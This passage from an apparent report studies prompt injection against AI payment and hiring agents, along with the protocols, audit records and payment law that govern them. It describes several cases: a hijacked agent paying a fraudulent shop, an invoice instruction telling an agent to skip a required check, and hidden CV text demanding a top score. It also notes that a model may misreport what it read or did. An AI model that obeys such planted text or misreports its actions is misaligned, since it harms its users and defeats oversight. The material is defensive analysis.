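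If Ortiz disputes the payment, the two sides can assemble the mandates and receipts, which AP2's designers intend as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". These would show that Ortiz's appointed agent placed this order within the limits Ortiz had approved, and that nobody had altered the records since. *Agents of Commerce* suggests that after a fraud, a payment processor could use such a record to see which party was accountable. Here the record would probably point to Ortiz, though payment law determines who bears the loss. None of the mandates or receipts includes the review page.

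### Broad limits and quick approvals

AP2's designers list this kind of attack as "manipulated discovery", in which a prompt injection makes the agent choose a malicious product. They say the constraints keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded". This helps, because a hijacked agent with an ordinary card number could spend far more than $200. But a limit high enough for the honest purchase also allows the theft, and Ortiz still loses 90% of the $200 limit.

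The $200 limit is also weaker than it sounds, because a hijacked agent might use one open mandate for several orders, each under $200. AP2 instructs the agent not to sign a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first. But the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent has to follow this rule, and that is the language model, which the designers assume an attacker may control. They suggest putting ordinary code between the model and the agent's signing key, and they say that wallets and card networks "may" reject overlapping mandates. One of these safeguards should be compulsory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which agents that retried a task or resumed after a crash could execute a single approval several times, unless the issuer kept its own count.

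A narrower mandate would stop the fraudulent purchase. In the shoe example in AP2's documentation, the user signs for one model of trainer in one size from one named merchant, with a $200 limit, and the mandate expires after an hour. If Ortiz had signed a mandate like that, the wallet would have refused to pay any other shop. But Ortiz would have had to choose the shoes and the shop, which is most of the work of shopping. People who want an agent to find a good deal at a shop they have never heard of need a broad mandate, which leaves them vulnerable to fraud through hostile pages.

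The usual answer is to ask the user again at the end. AP2 has a mode in which the user sees the finished order and approves it directly, and a wallet that can't determine whether a constraint is met may send the user back to that mode. Ortiz would then see the shop's name and the price, but a fraudster can choose a plausible name. The signature shows that the screen displayed the order and that Ortiz passed a fingerprint or similar check, but not that Ortiz read the order or had any way to judge the shop.

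The agent also writes the mandate that the user signs. Suppose Ortiz had asked for "a shop I've used before" and the agent had left that out. If Ortiz had approved the mandate in a hurry, it would be evidence that Ortiz had allowed payment to any shop, and only the text of the original request could correct it. A trusted surface could reduce this risk by showing which limits are missing as well as which are present. For example, the sentence "This allows payment to any shop" might make people stop and check before they sign.

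AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to obtain the user's consent and sign the mandate with its own key instead of the user's. The mandate then proves that the company vouches for Ortiz's approval, which is weaker evidence than Ortiz's own signature in a dispute between Ortiz and the company.

For now, an investigator is unlikely to find either kind of mandate. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets login standards, on 28 April 2026, and Mastercard contributed its own Verifiable Intent framework, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. The FIDO Alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group developing them. In June, Karan Katyal of the payments company Adyen said the industry had barely started, according to PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026). In October,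 PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that merchants, card issuers and networks still do not routinely exchange information about what the consumer authorised. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is working on a way for them to do so. A single format may never emerge, since PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win.

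In January, *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reported prompt-injection attacks on a working AP2 prototype and described the effect of such attacks on cryptographically governed payments as "largely untested".

### Labels on what the agent reads

Information-flow control deals directly with the review page by labeling each piece of data and carrying the labels forward to anything derived from it. An integrity label records how much the source can be trusted, and a confidentiality label records how sensitive the content is. Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy and allows or refuses the action.

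Two designs from 2025 applied this older idea to language-model agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, describes FIDES, which tracks both kinds of label through messages and tool calls. FIDES can also keep a tool's output in a variable that the model can use without seeing its contents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes CaMeL, in which one model writes the plan from the user's request alone and a second model, which cannot call tools, reads the outside material.

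Either could have protected Ortiz's price list, because a plan written from a request about delivery dates would have contained no step for sending email. The shoe purchase is harder to protect because "Pay the shop you chose" is a proper step in the plan, and the agent has to fill in the shop's name from something it read on the web. A hostile page can therefore misdirect the payment by supplying the name, without adding a step.

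The policy can then be too strict or too loose. If it never lets untrusted data determine a payee, the software will block payments to the fraudulent shop and to every honest shop that the agent finds online. If it lets untrusted data determine a payee for sums up to $200, both the honest purchase and the theft will go through. The labels are accurate under both policies, but they don't distinguish the fraudulent shop from the honest one.

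Published results look better than this, partly because many tests involve actions that the user's task gave the agent no reason to take. Shah and Kathrotia summarise several of these results. RTBAS, a 2025 system that uses models to judge which earlier text an action depends on, prevented every targeted attack in AgentDojo with a small loss of usefulness. In 2026, SEAgent blocked agents from gaining extra privileges, including in a confused-deputy attack that ran through several agents. Another 2026 system stopped all measured leakage from a shared store of company data, but only when it recorded 75% to 90% of the entries' origins, which suggests that labelling only the important data may not be enough.

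Poor records also make monitoring less useful. Kekatos and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor that checked them against general rules. It caught most of the attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. Shah and Kathrotia attribute these false alarms to logs that lacked approvals and timestamps, so the monitor could not distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones. If they are right, better logs would reduce false alarms from this kind of monitor.

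Labels also spread when an agent combines sources. If it summarises 20 passages and one came from an untrusted page, a cautious system must mark the whole summary untrusted, and before long all the material the agent works from carries that mark. Software can limit this by summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or by tracking the source of each claim.

The opposite fault is more dangerous. When agents condense their memories, they often keep a claim and drop the record of who made it. Zhan and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse and found it in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and memory system they tested. Ortiz's agent might read the hostile page on Monday, save the shop's name with the note "good shop for shoes", and on Friday treat the note as Ortiz's preference. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions in that study.

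For purchases, the most promising compromise is to let a page suggest a shop but require confirmation from a source the page's author doesn't control. A wallet could keep a list of merchants with a history of delivered orders and ask the user about any others. This would put new shops at a disadvantage, and a patient fraudster could buy a shop already on the list. But the check would have flagged the shop in this example, and it would interrupt Ortiz only about unfamiliar sellers.

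### A record at every transfer

Shah and Kathrotia propose a set of records rather than a new kind of permission. They focus on the harness, the ordinary code around a model that assembles its prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory. Conventional logs cover prompts and tool calls, but Shah and Kathrotia argue that much of what goes wrong happens when the harness moves information, such as from a web page into the prompt or from the prompt into long-term memory. Information can enter unchecked, be partly lost in a rewrite, or be only partly restored when the harness undoes a step.

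They define eight kinds of transfer and put an audit point at each. An observation brings in outside material, and context assembly loads rules and stored memories into the prompt. Compaction shortens a long history. A memory write saves something for later, and consolidation merges saved entries. An action changes something outside the agent, rollback restores an earlier state, and delegation hands work to another agent. At every audit point, the harness records the time, the component that acted, the responsible principal, the approval in force, and hashes and labels for the inputs and outputs. The harness writes these records itself because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, as Ash did.

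The main records of Ortiz's purchase would look something like this, in order of time.

| Record | What it would contain | What it shows about the page |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation token | Ortiz, and the shopping agent | Nothing |
| Open mandates | A $200 limit and no list of shops | Nothing |
| Observation | The page's address, a hash of its text, the label "untrusted" | The agent read it before choosing a shop |
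| Closed mandates | The shop, $180, the agent's signature | Nothing |
| Action | The payment, the approval behind it, links to the material that led to it | It was among the sources |
| Receipts | Payment and order accepted | Nothing |

The observation is therefore the first record that could reveal the page's influence, but it isn't enough alone, because the agent may have read a dozen pages about shoes, all of them untrusted. The action record narrows the search if it links the payment to particular pages. It may not, since a model draws on its whole prompt and software can't determine which parts mattered, so a cautiously designed harness would link the payment to all twelve pages. A text search could then find which pages mentioned the fraudulent shop. The hidden instruction appears only in the page's stored text, so the record should point to that text. Proving that the instruction caused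 the purchase would still take repeated runs, as it did for the bank transfer.

The records might also reveal Ortiz's other wishes. Harnesses often shorten, or compact, long conversations, and Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the shortened version kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. If Ortiz had said "a shop I've used before" early in a long exchange, the compaction record would show whether the harness had dropped that condition before the agent went shopping.

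#### What 240 runs tested

Shah and Kathrotia built the harness code and ran it on 240 sequences of steps. Half were normal, and the other 120 each had one of six kinds of fault, with 20 sequences for each kind. The faults included an injected page that misstated its own source, an approval used twice, and a memory that had lost its source. They compared their records with OpenTelemetry, a widely used tracing format, and with a log that recorded only tool calls.

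| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with a model for some checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the links between pieces of information reduced the share of faults traced correctly from 98.3% to 48.3%. This was a larger drop than removing any other tested part of the record caused, including the approval counts.

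The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older formats. Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that occur at the transfers they record, so a log without the relevant fields could not find them. The test confirms that the fields are sufficient for those faults, but it can't show how often such faults occur or whether the records would handle unplanned kinds of fault. Shah and Kathrotia say that live models and production systems still need broader testing.

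The shoe purchase would also be harder to detect than the faults in the test, because each of those broke a rule that software could check. Ortiz had allowed payment to any shop, so a payment within the limit breaks no rule, even if an untrusted page led to it. The system would raise no alarm, and its records would become useful only after Ortiz complained that the shoes hadn't come.

### Hash chains

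A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, the fingerprint of each entry covers the one before it. If the entries are *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ and the hash function is *H*, the log stores

*h*₁ = *H*(*r*₁), *h*₂ = *H*(*r*₂, *h*₁), *h*₃ = *H*(*r*₃, *h*₂).

Editing *r*₁ changes *h*₁, which then no longer fits *h*₂. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle also breaks the chain, but removing entries from the end does not. Anyone who controls the whole log can also alter an entry and recompute every fingerprint after it. To detect either change, a reader needs a copy of the latest fingerprint kept where the log's owner can't alter it. Agent Flight Recorder, a 2026 system that Shah and Kathrotia describe, can publish its fingerprints on a public ledger. In tests on synthetic data, it detected edits,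 deletions and reordering.

This matters for Ortiz because the company that runs the agent also runs the log, and that company is the likely opponent in a dispute. Shah and Kathrotia's threat model excludes an operator who can rewrite the store. A simple remedy, which AP2 doesn't require, would be to put the log's latest fingerprint into the closed mandate when the agent signs it. The wallet would then hold a copy of the fingerprint from before anyone knew there would be a dispute.

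A chain protects whatever the harness wrote, even if it is false. Suppose the hostile page contained the line "Source: Ortiz's approved suppliers" and the harness copied that into the field for the page's origin. The entry would be wrong from the start, like Connexin's forged messages, but every fingerprint would still verify. An auditor who checked them could correctly report that the log was unaltered, and would then look for the fault in Ortiz's list of suppliers.

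Kekatos and colleagues tried this sort of trick in their replay study. One planted line defeated a simple check on the source of data in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by tying each result to the tool call that produced it, so that the label came from the harness's record of where it had sent the agent, regardless of any claims on the page. Generally, the origin field should hold something the recording software observed directly. "Fetched from this address at 14:02" meets that standard, while "from an approved supplier" needs a check against a list.

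A chain also provides no evidence of events that nobody logged. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that an attacker might steer an agent towards a route the harness doesn't record, or flood the log with events, and they leave both problems unsolved.

### Keeping the page

The records themselves add little overhead. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, they averaged 524 bytes each, and writing one usually took well under a tenth of a millisecond. A run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte of records. A service with a million such runs a day would produce half a terabyte a day, a noticeable but hardly prohibitive expense.

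The records contain hashes and pointers, though, and Ortiz needs the text. If the fraudster has edited the review page since the purchase, a hash can prove that the page has changed but can't recover the hidden sentence, so somebody has to have kept a copy. Text is fairly small, but for agents that view pages as images, full screenshots for a thousand transfers take hundreds of megabytes or more, and a harness can't fetch an old screen again.

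Privacy is the stronger objection, because an agent's full context might include Ortiz's mailbox, the firm's price list and everything Ortiz has said to the agent. AP2 is designed to keep the user's prompts private and to give each party only the parts of a mandate that it needs. That suits a routine purchase, but it leaves the wallet and the bank with the records that do not mention the page. Shah and Kathrotia would keep full text in an encrypted store with restricted access. They would also have to keep any session that fed the agent's memory for as long as the memory lasts, which could be years for a personal assistant.

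The conflict is smaller in this example because the most useful evidence, the review page, was on the public web. A provider could store outside pages separately from the user's own messages and files, and keep them longer. Ortiz could then show the bank the page the agent had read without handing over the mailbox. This works less well when the hostile text is in an email or a support ticket, where the attacker's words are mixed with other people's. Even a list of the public pages an agent has read can reveal its user's illness or job search, so the user should decide whether to release it.

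Mandates need the same care, but AP2's specification doesn't cover how to keep or retrieve them. Only the shopping agent and the merchant are expected to be able to provide the Checkout Mandate. In Ortiz's case the merchant is the thief, so the evidence of what Ortiz agreed to buy depends on the records of the agent that the thief misled.

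## Payment law when the record says the customer authorised the transfer

Suppose Ortiz's wholesale firm lets its AI agent pay suppliers from its bank account. An invoice for $40,000 arrives with a real supplier's name and a fraudster's account number. The agent pays it using the firm's credentials, and the bank records an authenticated payment from a customer. Under American law, the firm's chance of recovering the money from the bank depends mainly on whether the bank followed an agreed security procedure, and much less on who misled the agent. If the $40,000 came from Ortiz's personal account, different rules would apply, and the source of the instruction could matter much more.

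No court appears to have ruled on a payment by a hijacked AI agent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) reports that courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems by October 2025. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, reports in its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by agents. Lawyers therefore have to argue from rules that legislators and judges made with employees, relatives and thieves in mind.

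The invoice could simply be false, like those that fool human bookkeepers. It could also contain a hidden instruction to the agent, such as to skip a check that Ortiz requires whenever a supplier's account number changes. The bank's record would be the same in both cases, but the law may treat them differently.

### Article 4A and the firm's bank

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code is a model law on bank transfers. All 50 states and the District of Columbia have adopted it in nearly identical form, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. Article 4A covers commercial payment orders and wire transfers, but not cards or cheques.

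Section 4A-202, available in a current version as the Vermont General Assembly's *Authorized and verified payment orders*, gives two ways for a payment order to bind a customer. Under the first, the customer authorised the order or is bound by it under agency law. Under the second, the order is effective "whether or not authorized", provided that:

1. the bank and the customer had agreed on a security procedure for verifying orders;
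2. the procedure was a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorised orders;
3. the bank proves that it accepted the order in good faith and followed both the procedure and any recorded instruction from the customer restricting payments.

If the bank meets these conditions, the firm would ordinarily bear the loss even if Ortiz proved that a fraudster's hidden sentence caused the payment.

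The official comments, which the South Carolina Legislature reprints, explain why the drafters went beyond agency law. A bank often receives an order as a message on a screen and can't tell who caused it to be sent or whether that person had authority, so it relies on a test of the message. The drafters thought that banks and customers could best prevent fraud by using good tests, so they gave banks a reason to offer such tests and customers a reason to guard their codes.

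Section 4A-201, as printed in South Carolina's *Journal of the Senate* (1995), defines a security procedure as a method that the bank and customer have agreed on to verify orders or detect errors. It might use codes, encryption or a phone call to the customer. A check that the bank runs on its own initiative doesn't qualify.

A judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable, considering the customer's wishes, the usual size and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. According to *Online Banking Security Procedures for Commercial Customers*, a federal appeals court in 2012 found that Ocean Bank's procedures were not commercially reasonable. A criminal had recorded the passwords and security answers of employees at Patco, a small construction company, and placed fraudulent orders over seven days. The court held that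 the bank could be liable for losses of more than $345,000. But in *Niram, Inc. v. Sterling National Bank*, Judge Vyskocil (2023) ruled for the bank when a customer tried to recover over $8.5 million in wire transfers that followed an online "spoofing" attack.

An agent could affect this test only if the bank knew about it, because the judge considers only what the bank knew of the customer's circumstances. If Ortiz had told the bank that software would be sending the firm's orders, the firm could argue that a password was no longer enough and that the bank should have offered to phone about new payees. That argument would fail if the bank had offered this, Ortiz had refused, and the firm had agreed in a record to be bound by orders that passed the password check.

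### The way out under section 4A-203

A customer can escape an unauthorised but verified order by proving who did not cause it. Under section 4A-203, in the New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, the bank can't keep the money if the customer proves that neither of the following caused the order, "directly or indirectly":

- a person whom the customer had ever entrusted with duties concerning payment orders or the security procedure;
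- a person who gained access to the customer's transmitting facilities, or who obtained information that helped to breach the procedure from a source the customer controlled.

The second condition applies even if the customer was not at fault. The official comments explain that a thief must get the necessary codes from either the customer's side or the bank's, and the section assigns the loss to the side they came from.

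A hijacked agent fits these categories badly. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Commercial Code Amendments (2022)* defines a "person" as an individual, a corporation or another "legal or commercial entity", which does not naturally include software. Courts may keep to that wording because the official comments to Article 4A, as quoted in materials from the University at Buffalo School of Law, describe "precise and detailed rules" rather than flexible principles. The firm could then argue that it had entrusted no person with the payment, and that the fraudster had sent an invoice but never obtained a password or access to the firm's systems.

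If a company runs the agent for the firm, the bank could answer that the firm entrusted payment orders to that company, which counts as a person. If the agent runs on the firm's own computers, the bank could point to Ortiz, who set it up and so may have caused the payment "indirectly". The bank could also argue that the agent was one of the firm's transmitting facilities, and that the fraudster gained access to it by controlling what it did.

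The last argument creates a problem for the firm, because any evidence that the fraudster controlled the agent is also evidence that the fraudster had access to the firm's facilities. If the firm instead shows that the agent was merely fooled by a false invoice, the bank can argue that the payment was authorised. Ortiz's firm would probably lose either way, because the weakness was on its side and the bank could have done little about it.

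A bank that can't rely on these rules must refund the payment under section 4A-204. A customer who reports an unauthorised payment late can lose the interest on the refund, but not the refund itself. Section 4A-205 gives some relief for mistakes such as a wrong account number, but only if the bank skipped an agreed error check that would have caught the mistake.

### Actual authority, apparent authority and a disloyal agent

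If the bank had no valid security procedure, or didn't follow the one it had, the result depends on agency law. The standard summary of that law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it.

An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. This includes implied authority to fill in details. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an assistant told to send a document overnight for up to $100. The assistant may choose the courier, but would have to cover the extra $50 if the delivery cost $150.

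A human bookkeeper whose job is to pay invoices would probably have actual authority to pay one that looked genuine, and the firm would bear the loss. But if Ortiz had told the bookkeeper to phone the supplier about any new account number, and the bookkeeper obeyed a note on the invoice saying not to bother, the bookkeeper could not reasonably believe that Ortiz wanted the invoice paid without the call. By the same reasoning, the agent's payment would be unauthorised, and Ortiz's standing instructions and the invoice's full text would be the evidence.

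Apparent authority protects outsiders when something the principal did, such as giving an employee a senior title, leads them to reasonably believe that somebody may act for the principal. A bank that never knew about the agent can hardly have believed it had authority, even though the firm arguably gave it apparent authority by handing over its banking credentials. According to the official comments to Article 4A, agency doctrines give banks little protection when an order arrives electronically, so the bank might well bear the loss here.

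#### An agent working for the other side

The *Restatement* also covers agents who betray their principals. The law normally treats a principal as knowing what the agent knows, but not when the agent acts against the principal, intending to serve only itself or somebody else. This exception seems to fit a bribed bookkeeper and, loosely, a hijacked AI agent.

The exception would help Ortiz's firm little against the bank, because it does not apply where an outsider who dealt with the principal in good faith needs protection. It would be more useful against the fraudster. If the fraudster claimed that the agent had checked the invoice and accepted it for the firm, Ortiz could answer that the fraudster had turned the agent against its principal. The fraudster also could not claim to have believed in the agent's authority, because the fraudster had caused the breach.

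Courts would also have to decide whether software can "intend" to serve another person. Riedl and Desai discuss loyalty mainly in cases where an agent's supplier tells it to favour certain sellers over the user's interests. A hidden instruction produces a similar conflict even when the supplier is loyal.

#### Whether software can be an agent in law

The strongest objection comes from the *Restatement* itself, whose comments treat a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, incapable of being a principal or an agent. Legal agency also requires both sides to consent, and software doesn't consent in that sense. Riedl and Desai add that the law controls human agents partly through the threat of damages and criminal penalties, which cannot deter a program. Ortiz's firm also could not recover $40,000 from the software, because software owns nothing.

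Riedl and Desai nevertheless favour using agency law as a guide. Courts have spent centuries on the problem of incomplete instructions, and the doctrine covers both the principal and the outsider who deals with the agent. It also prevents a principal from keeping an agent's good bargains and disowning the bad ones. Without that protection, sellers would have little reason to deal with agents.

Refusing to apply agency law might not help Ortiz. If the agent is only an instrument, a court might treat its payment as Ortiz's own act, as if Ortiz had pressed the wrong key, and the agent would have no limited authority to exceed. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that a uniform law on electronic transactions, adopted in most states but not New York, already allows programs to form contracts that no individual has reviewed. It seems fairer to ask what Ortiz had permitted, and a court could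 do so without deciding that the software is a legal agent.

### Regulation E and Ortiz's personal account

Suppose instead that the false invoice is for a new roof on Ortiz's house and the agent pays it from Ortiz's personal account. Regulation E, which implements the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. But Goodwin places all wire transfers under Article 4A, so if the agent paid by wire, Ortiz would probably be in much the same position as the firm.

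BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, which reproduces the regulation, defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. Apparent authority is not enough to defeat Ortiz's claim. But the definition excludes a transfer by someone the consumer gave the means of access to the account, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

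How much Ortiz loses depends on that exclusion. If the transfer was unauthorised and Ortiz reports it within two days of discovering it, the loss is at most $50. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer is "fully liable" when a family member or co-worker with the means of access exceeds the authority given. If the same rule applies to the agent, Ortiz loses $40,000.

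The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits "person" to a natural person or an organisation, so the agent probably doesn't qualify. A court could still attribute the transfer to somebody else.

| Who initiated the transfer? | Reasoning | Ortiz's likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ortiz | The agent was a tool, so no other person initiated it | $40,000 |
| The company running the agent | Ortiz gave an organisation the means of access, and it exceeded its authority | $40,000 |
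| The fraudster | An outsider without authority used the agent to reach the account | Up to $50, if reported promptly |

The argument in the second row is the bank's best one when Ortiz has entered bank details into a company's service. It works whether or not software can be a person. The argument is weaker if Ortiz runs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw at home, because there may be no company that received the details. The bank would then have to argue that Ortiz initiated the transfer.

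For the third row, Ortiz could compare the fraudster to a thief who steals a debit card that Ortiz had lent to a cousin. Ortiz gave the card to the cousin, not to the thief, so the exclusion should not apply. The bank would answer that the fraudster never held the card or the password, and is more like someone who persuades the cousin to pay a false invoice.

The bank's comparison is clearly better if the invoice was merely false. It is probably still better if the invoice contained a hidden instruction, since the agent kept the credentials throughout, but in that case Ortiz has a serious argument. The CFPB's interpretation also counts a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the means of access from the consumer through fraud. That would help Ortiz if the agent had been a fake sold by the criminal, but it is harder to apply to an honest service that a criminal later misled.

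#### What lawyers and banks have argued

Goodwin considers disputes between users and banks "largely settled", with users bearing the loss once they have handed over their credentials, unless they had told the bank of a revocation or the bank broke its own security procedures. Lande (2026), whose firm advises banks, worries in *New Reg E Liability* that banks could end up paying for agents' mistakes, and asks whether an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets has in effect stolen the customer's debit card. The Consumer Bankers Association asks what happens when somebody compromises an agent, but does not answer the question. According to Digital Transactions (2026), a payments trade publication, there is no established way to divide the loss between the customer, the agent and the bank.

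Goodwin's confidence is reasonable for an agent that misunderstands its user, because the rule about relatives and co-workers covers a very similar case, but it seems premature for a hijacked agent, where an outsider with no authority chose who would receive the money.

Whether Ortiz benefited should be easier to settle, since Ortiz got nothing for the payment to a fraudster. Under the regulation, a transfer that benefits the consumer isn't unauthorised. If the agent had broken Ortiz's rules but paid a real roofer for a roof, the claim would probably fail for that reason alone. The Consumer Bankers Association's paper reverses this test by saying that the exclusion doesn't apply if the consumer benefits.

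The bank also has the burden of proving that the transfer was authorised. A log of valid credentials would help, but proof that Ortiz had connected the agent to the account would help more. Ortiz would want the invoice as the agent received it and the instructions the agent had at the time.

#### Credit cards

Ortiz would have better prospects after a credit card payment. Regulation Z caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, and the card networks' own rules reduce it to zero. But a payment counts as authorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". This test is wider than Regulation E's, and Goodwin thinks it arguably covers an agent that went beyond its instructions.

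A cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods or services that never arrived. Ortiz could admit that the agent had authority and still contest the charge because nobody built the roof. The same right could help recover the $180 that the fraudulent shop took for shoes, if Ortiz paid by credit card. Goodwin points out that the merchant usually bears the loss in practice. This protects the cardholder but exposes honest merchants to disputes from customers who merely dislike what their agents chose. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how a merchant can prove authorisation when the cardholder took no part in the purchase.

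The card networks have begun to respond with rules for agent payments. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer these payments to register, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep detailed records. Following these rules should protect a company from network fines but not from a customer's lawsuit.

An agent may also choose the payment method, perhaps to save money. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that new payment systems, including some based on cryptocurrency, may lack the protections of cards. If the agent avoids the card networks to save Ortiz 2% on the roof, Ortiz could lose the right to dispute the payment and might not know that the agent had made this choice.

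### Consent in the European Union

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies having authorised a payment, the bank's record that somebody used the payer's credentials is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation. The bank has to refund an unauthorised payment promptly, and the payer's share of the loss is normally no more than €50, unless the payer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with the credentials. Businesses can agree with their banks to give up some of these protections, including the rule on proof.

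PSD2 has no rule for AI agents. A European bank would say that the agent gave consent in the agreed form, for example by entering the right code. A consumer in Ortiz's position would reply that a code entered on a fraudster's instruction isn't the payer's consent. The bank might then argue that giving an agent the code was gross negligence. If that argument succeeded, the consumer would bear the whole loss. The bank would have a much stronger case if the consumer had personally approved the payment on a phone after the agent presented the false invoice, because the payer would have consented, even though they were deceived.

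The European Commission proposed the Payment Services Regulation in June 2023 to replace PSD2, and the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on it on 27 November 2025. The agreed text includes a long transition period, so PSD2, as implemented in national law, still governs payments made in December 2026. The new regulation makes banks refund some consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. That rule would not cover someone who paid a false invoice from a fraudster posing as a roofer.

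### The company that supplied the agent

If the bank keeps the money, Ortiz can try to recover it from the agent's supplier. Goodwin considers this type of dispute riskier and less settled. It expects courts to decide each case on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. It advises suppliers to record exactly what the user reviewed and approved, because "a voice prompt or checkbox is not enough". A payment mandate would be one such record.

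Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Ortiz would still have to prove the rest of the claim against the supplier, which could dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or blame Ortiz for careless settings.

If an agent was hijacked, its supplier would have little need for the defence that AB 316 forbids, because it could argue that a criminal had directed the agent. AB 316 does not appear to prevent this argument. The supplier might use the hidden sentence to blame the fraudster, while Ortiz might use it to show that the supplier had sold an agent that followed instructions in invoices. The court would then have to decide whether the supplier should have guarded against such attacks, which would be difficult to call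 unforeseeable after the publicity they have received.

The law applies equally to those who use AI. If the agent had emailed a customer's confidential prices to a competitor and the customer sued Ortiz's firm, the firm could not defend itself by saying the agent had acted alone.

Contracts may matter more than any of this. The Consumer Bankers Association reports doubts that many consumers would sue over small losses, because of legal fees and clauses that require arbitration and restrict class actions. A $40,000 loss is more likely to justify the cost of suing, but the terms of service may still limit what Ortiz can recover. The EU's new product liability directive treats AI systems as products and makes some claims easier to prove (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026), but it excludes purely financial losses, so it would not cover money lost through a mistaken payment.

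### Who bears the $40,000

These are the likely results between Ortiz's side and the bank or card company, before any claim against the agent's supplier. The fraudster owes the money in every version but will usually be hard to find or unable to repay it.

| Payer and circumstances | Who probably bears the loss | Evidence that could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Firm; the bank followed an agreed, reasonable procedure | The firm | A recorded instruction restricting new payees, which the bank ignored |
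| Firm; no valid procedure, and the invoice was merely false | The firm, if the agent was allowed to pay such invoices | An earlier rule from Ortiz that the payment broke |
| Firm; no valid procedure, and a hidden instruction overrode Ortiz's rule | The bank | Proof that Ortiz had withdrawn the rule |
| Consumer; a company runs the agent | Ortiz | A notice to the bank, before the payment, that the agent's access had ended |
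| Consumer; Ortiz runs the agent at home | Probably Ortiz, but this is the least certain case | Proof that a hidden instruction caused the payment, if the court accepts that the fraudster initiated it |
| Consumer; credit card | The merchant's side | Proof that the roofer did the work |
| EU consumer; the agent supplied the code | Unclear | A record of what the consumer had agreed to and personally approved |

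Records of the agent's instructions could decide the third and fifth cases, where a court would have to ask who directed the payment. In the first case, those records would probably change nothing, because the bank only has to show that it followed the agreed procedure. The firm would do better with a limit given to the bank before the invoice arrived, such as "Phone Ortiz before paying any new account more than $5,000". Under the Vermont text, the limit no longer has to be on paper and can be an electronic record. The firm should also make sure that the agent's credentials can't change the limit.

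## What logging rules require and what they take for granted

Payment law allocates losses but doesn't specify what an agent's log must contain. The EU's AI Act regulates logs for the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include software that filters job applications, where an applicant can easily hide text.

Suppose a Dutch transport company receives 400 applications for a manager's job. An agent bought from a software supplier reads them, scores each out of 100 and passes the ten highest scorers to a recruiter. One applicant, Visser, has hidden an instruction in a CV, in white type on a white background, for any AI system reading it to award the top score. Visser gets 98 and comes first. Bakker, who would have been tenth, comes eleventh and hears nothing more.

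Under the Act, the supplier is the provider because it puts the system on the market, and the transport company is the deployer because it uses the system. Whoever wrote the sentence is a wrong principal, because applicants may submit an application but may not set its score.

### What the log must contain

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, requires the log to cover events relevant to three purposes:

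- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

Article 12 specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These logs must record the period of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, wrongly gives much the same list as the minimum for all high-risk systems.

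For the screening agent, the likely position is as follows.

| Record | Must the log contain it? | What it shows about the hidden sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gave Visser's application 98 at 10:42 | Almost certainly | Nothing |
| The recruiter accepted the shortlist | Probably | Nothing |
| The version of the model | Probably | Nothing, though a replay would need it |
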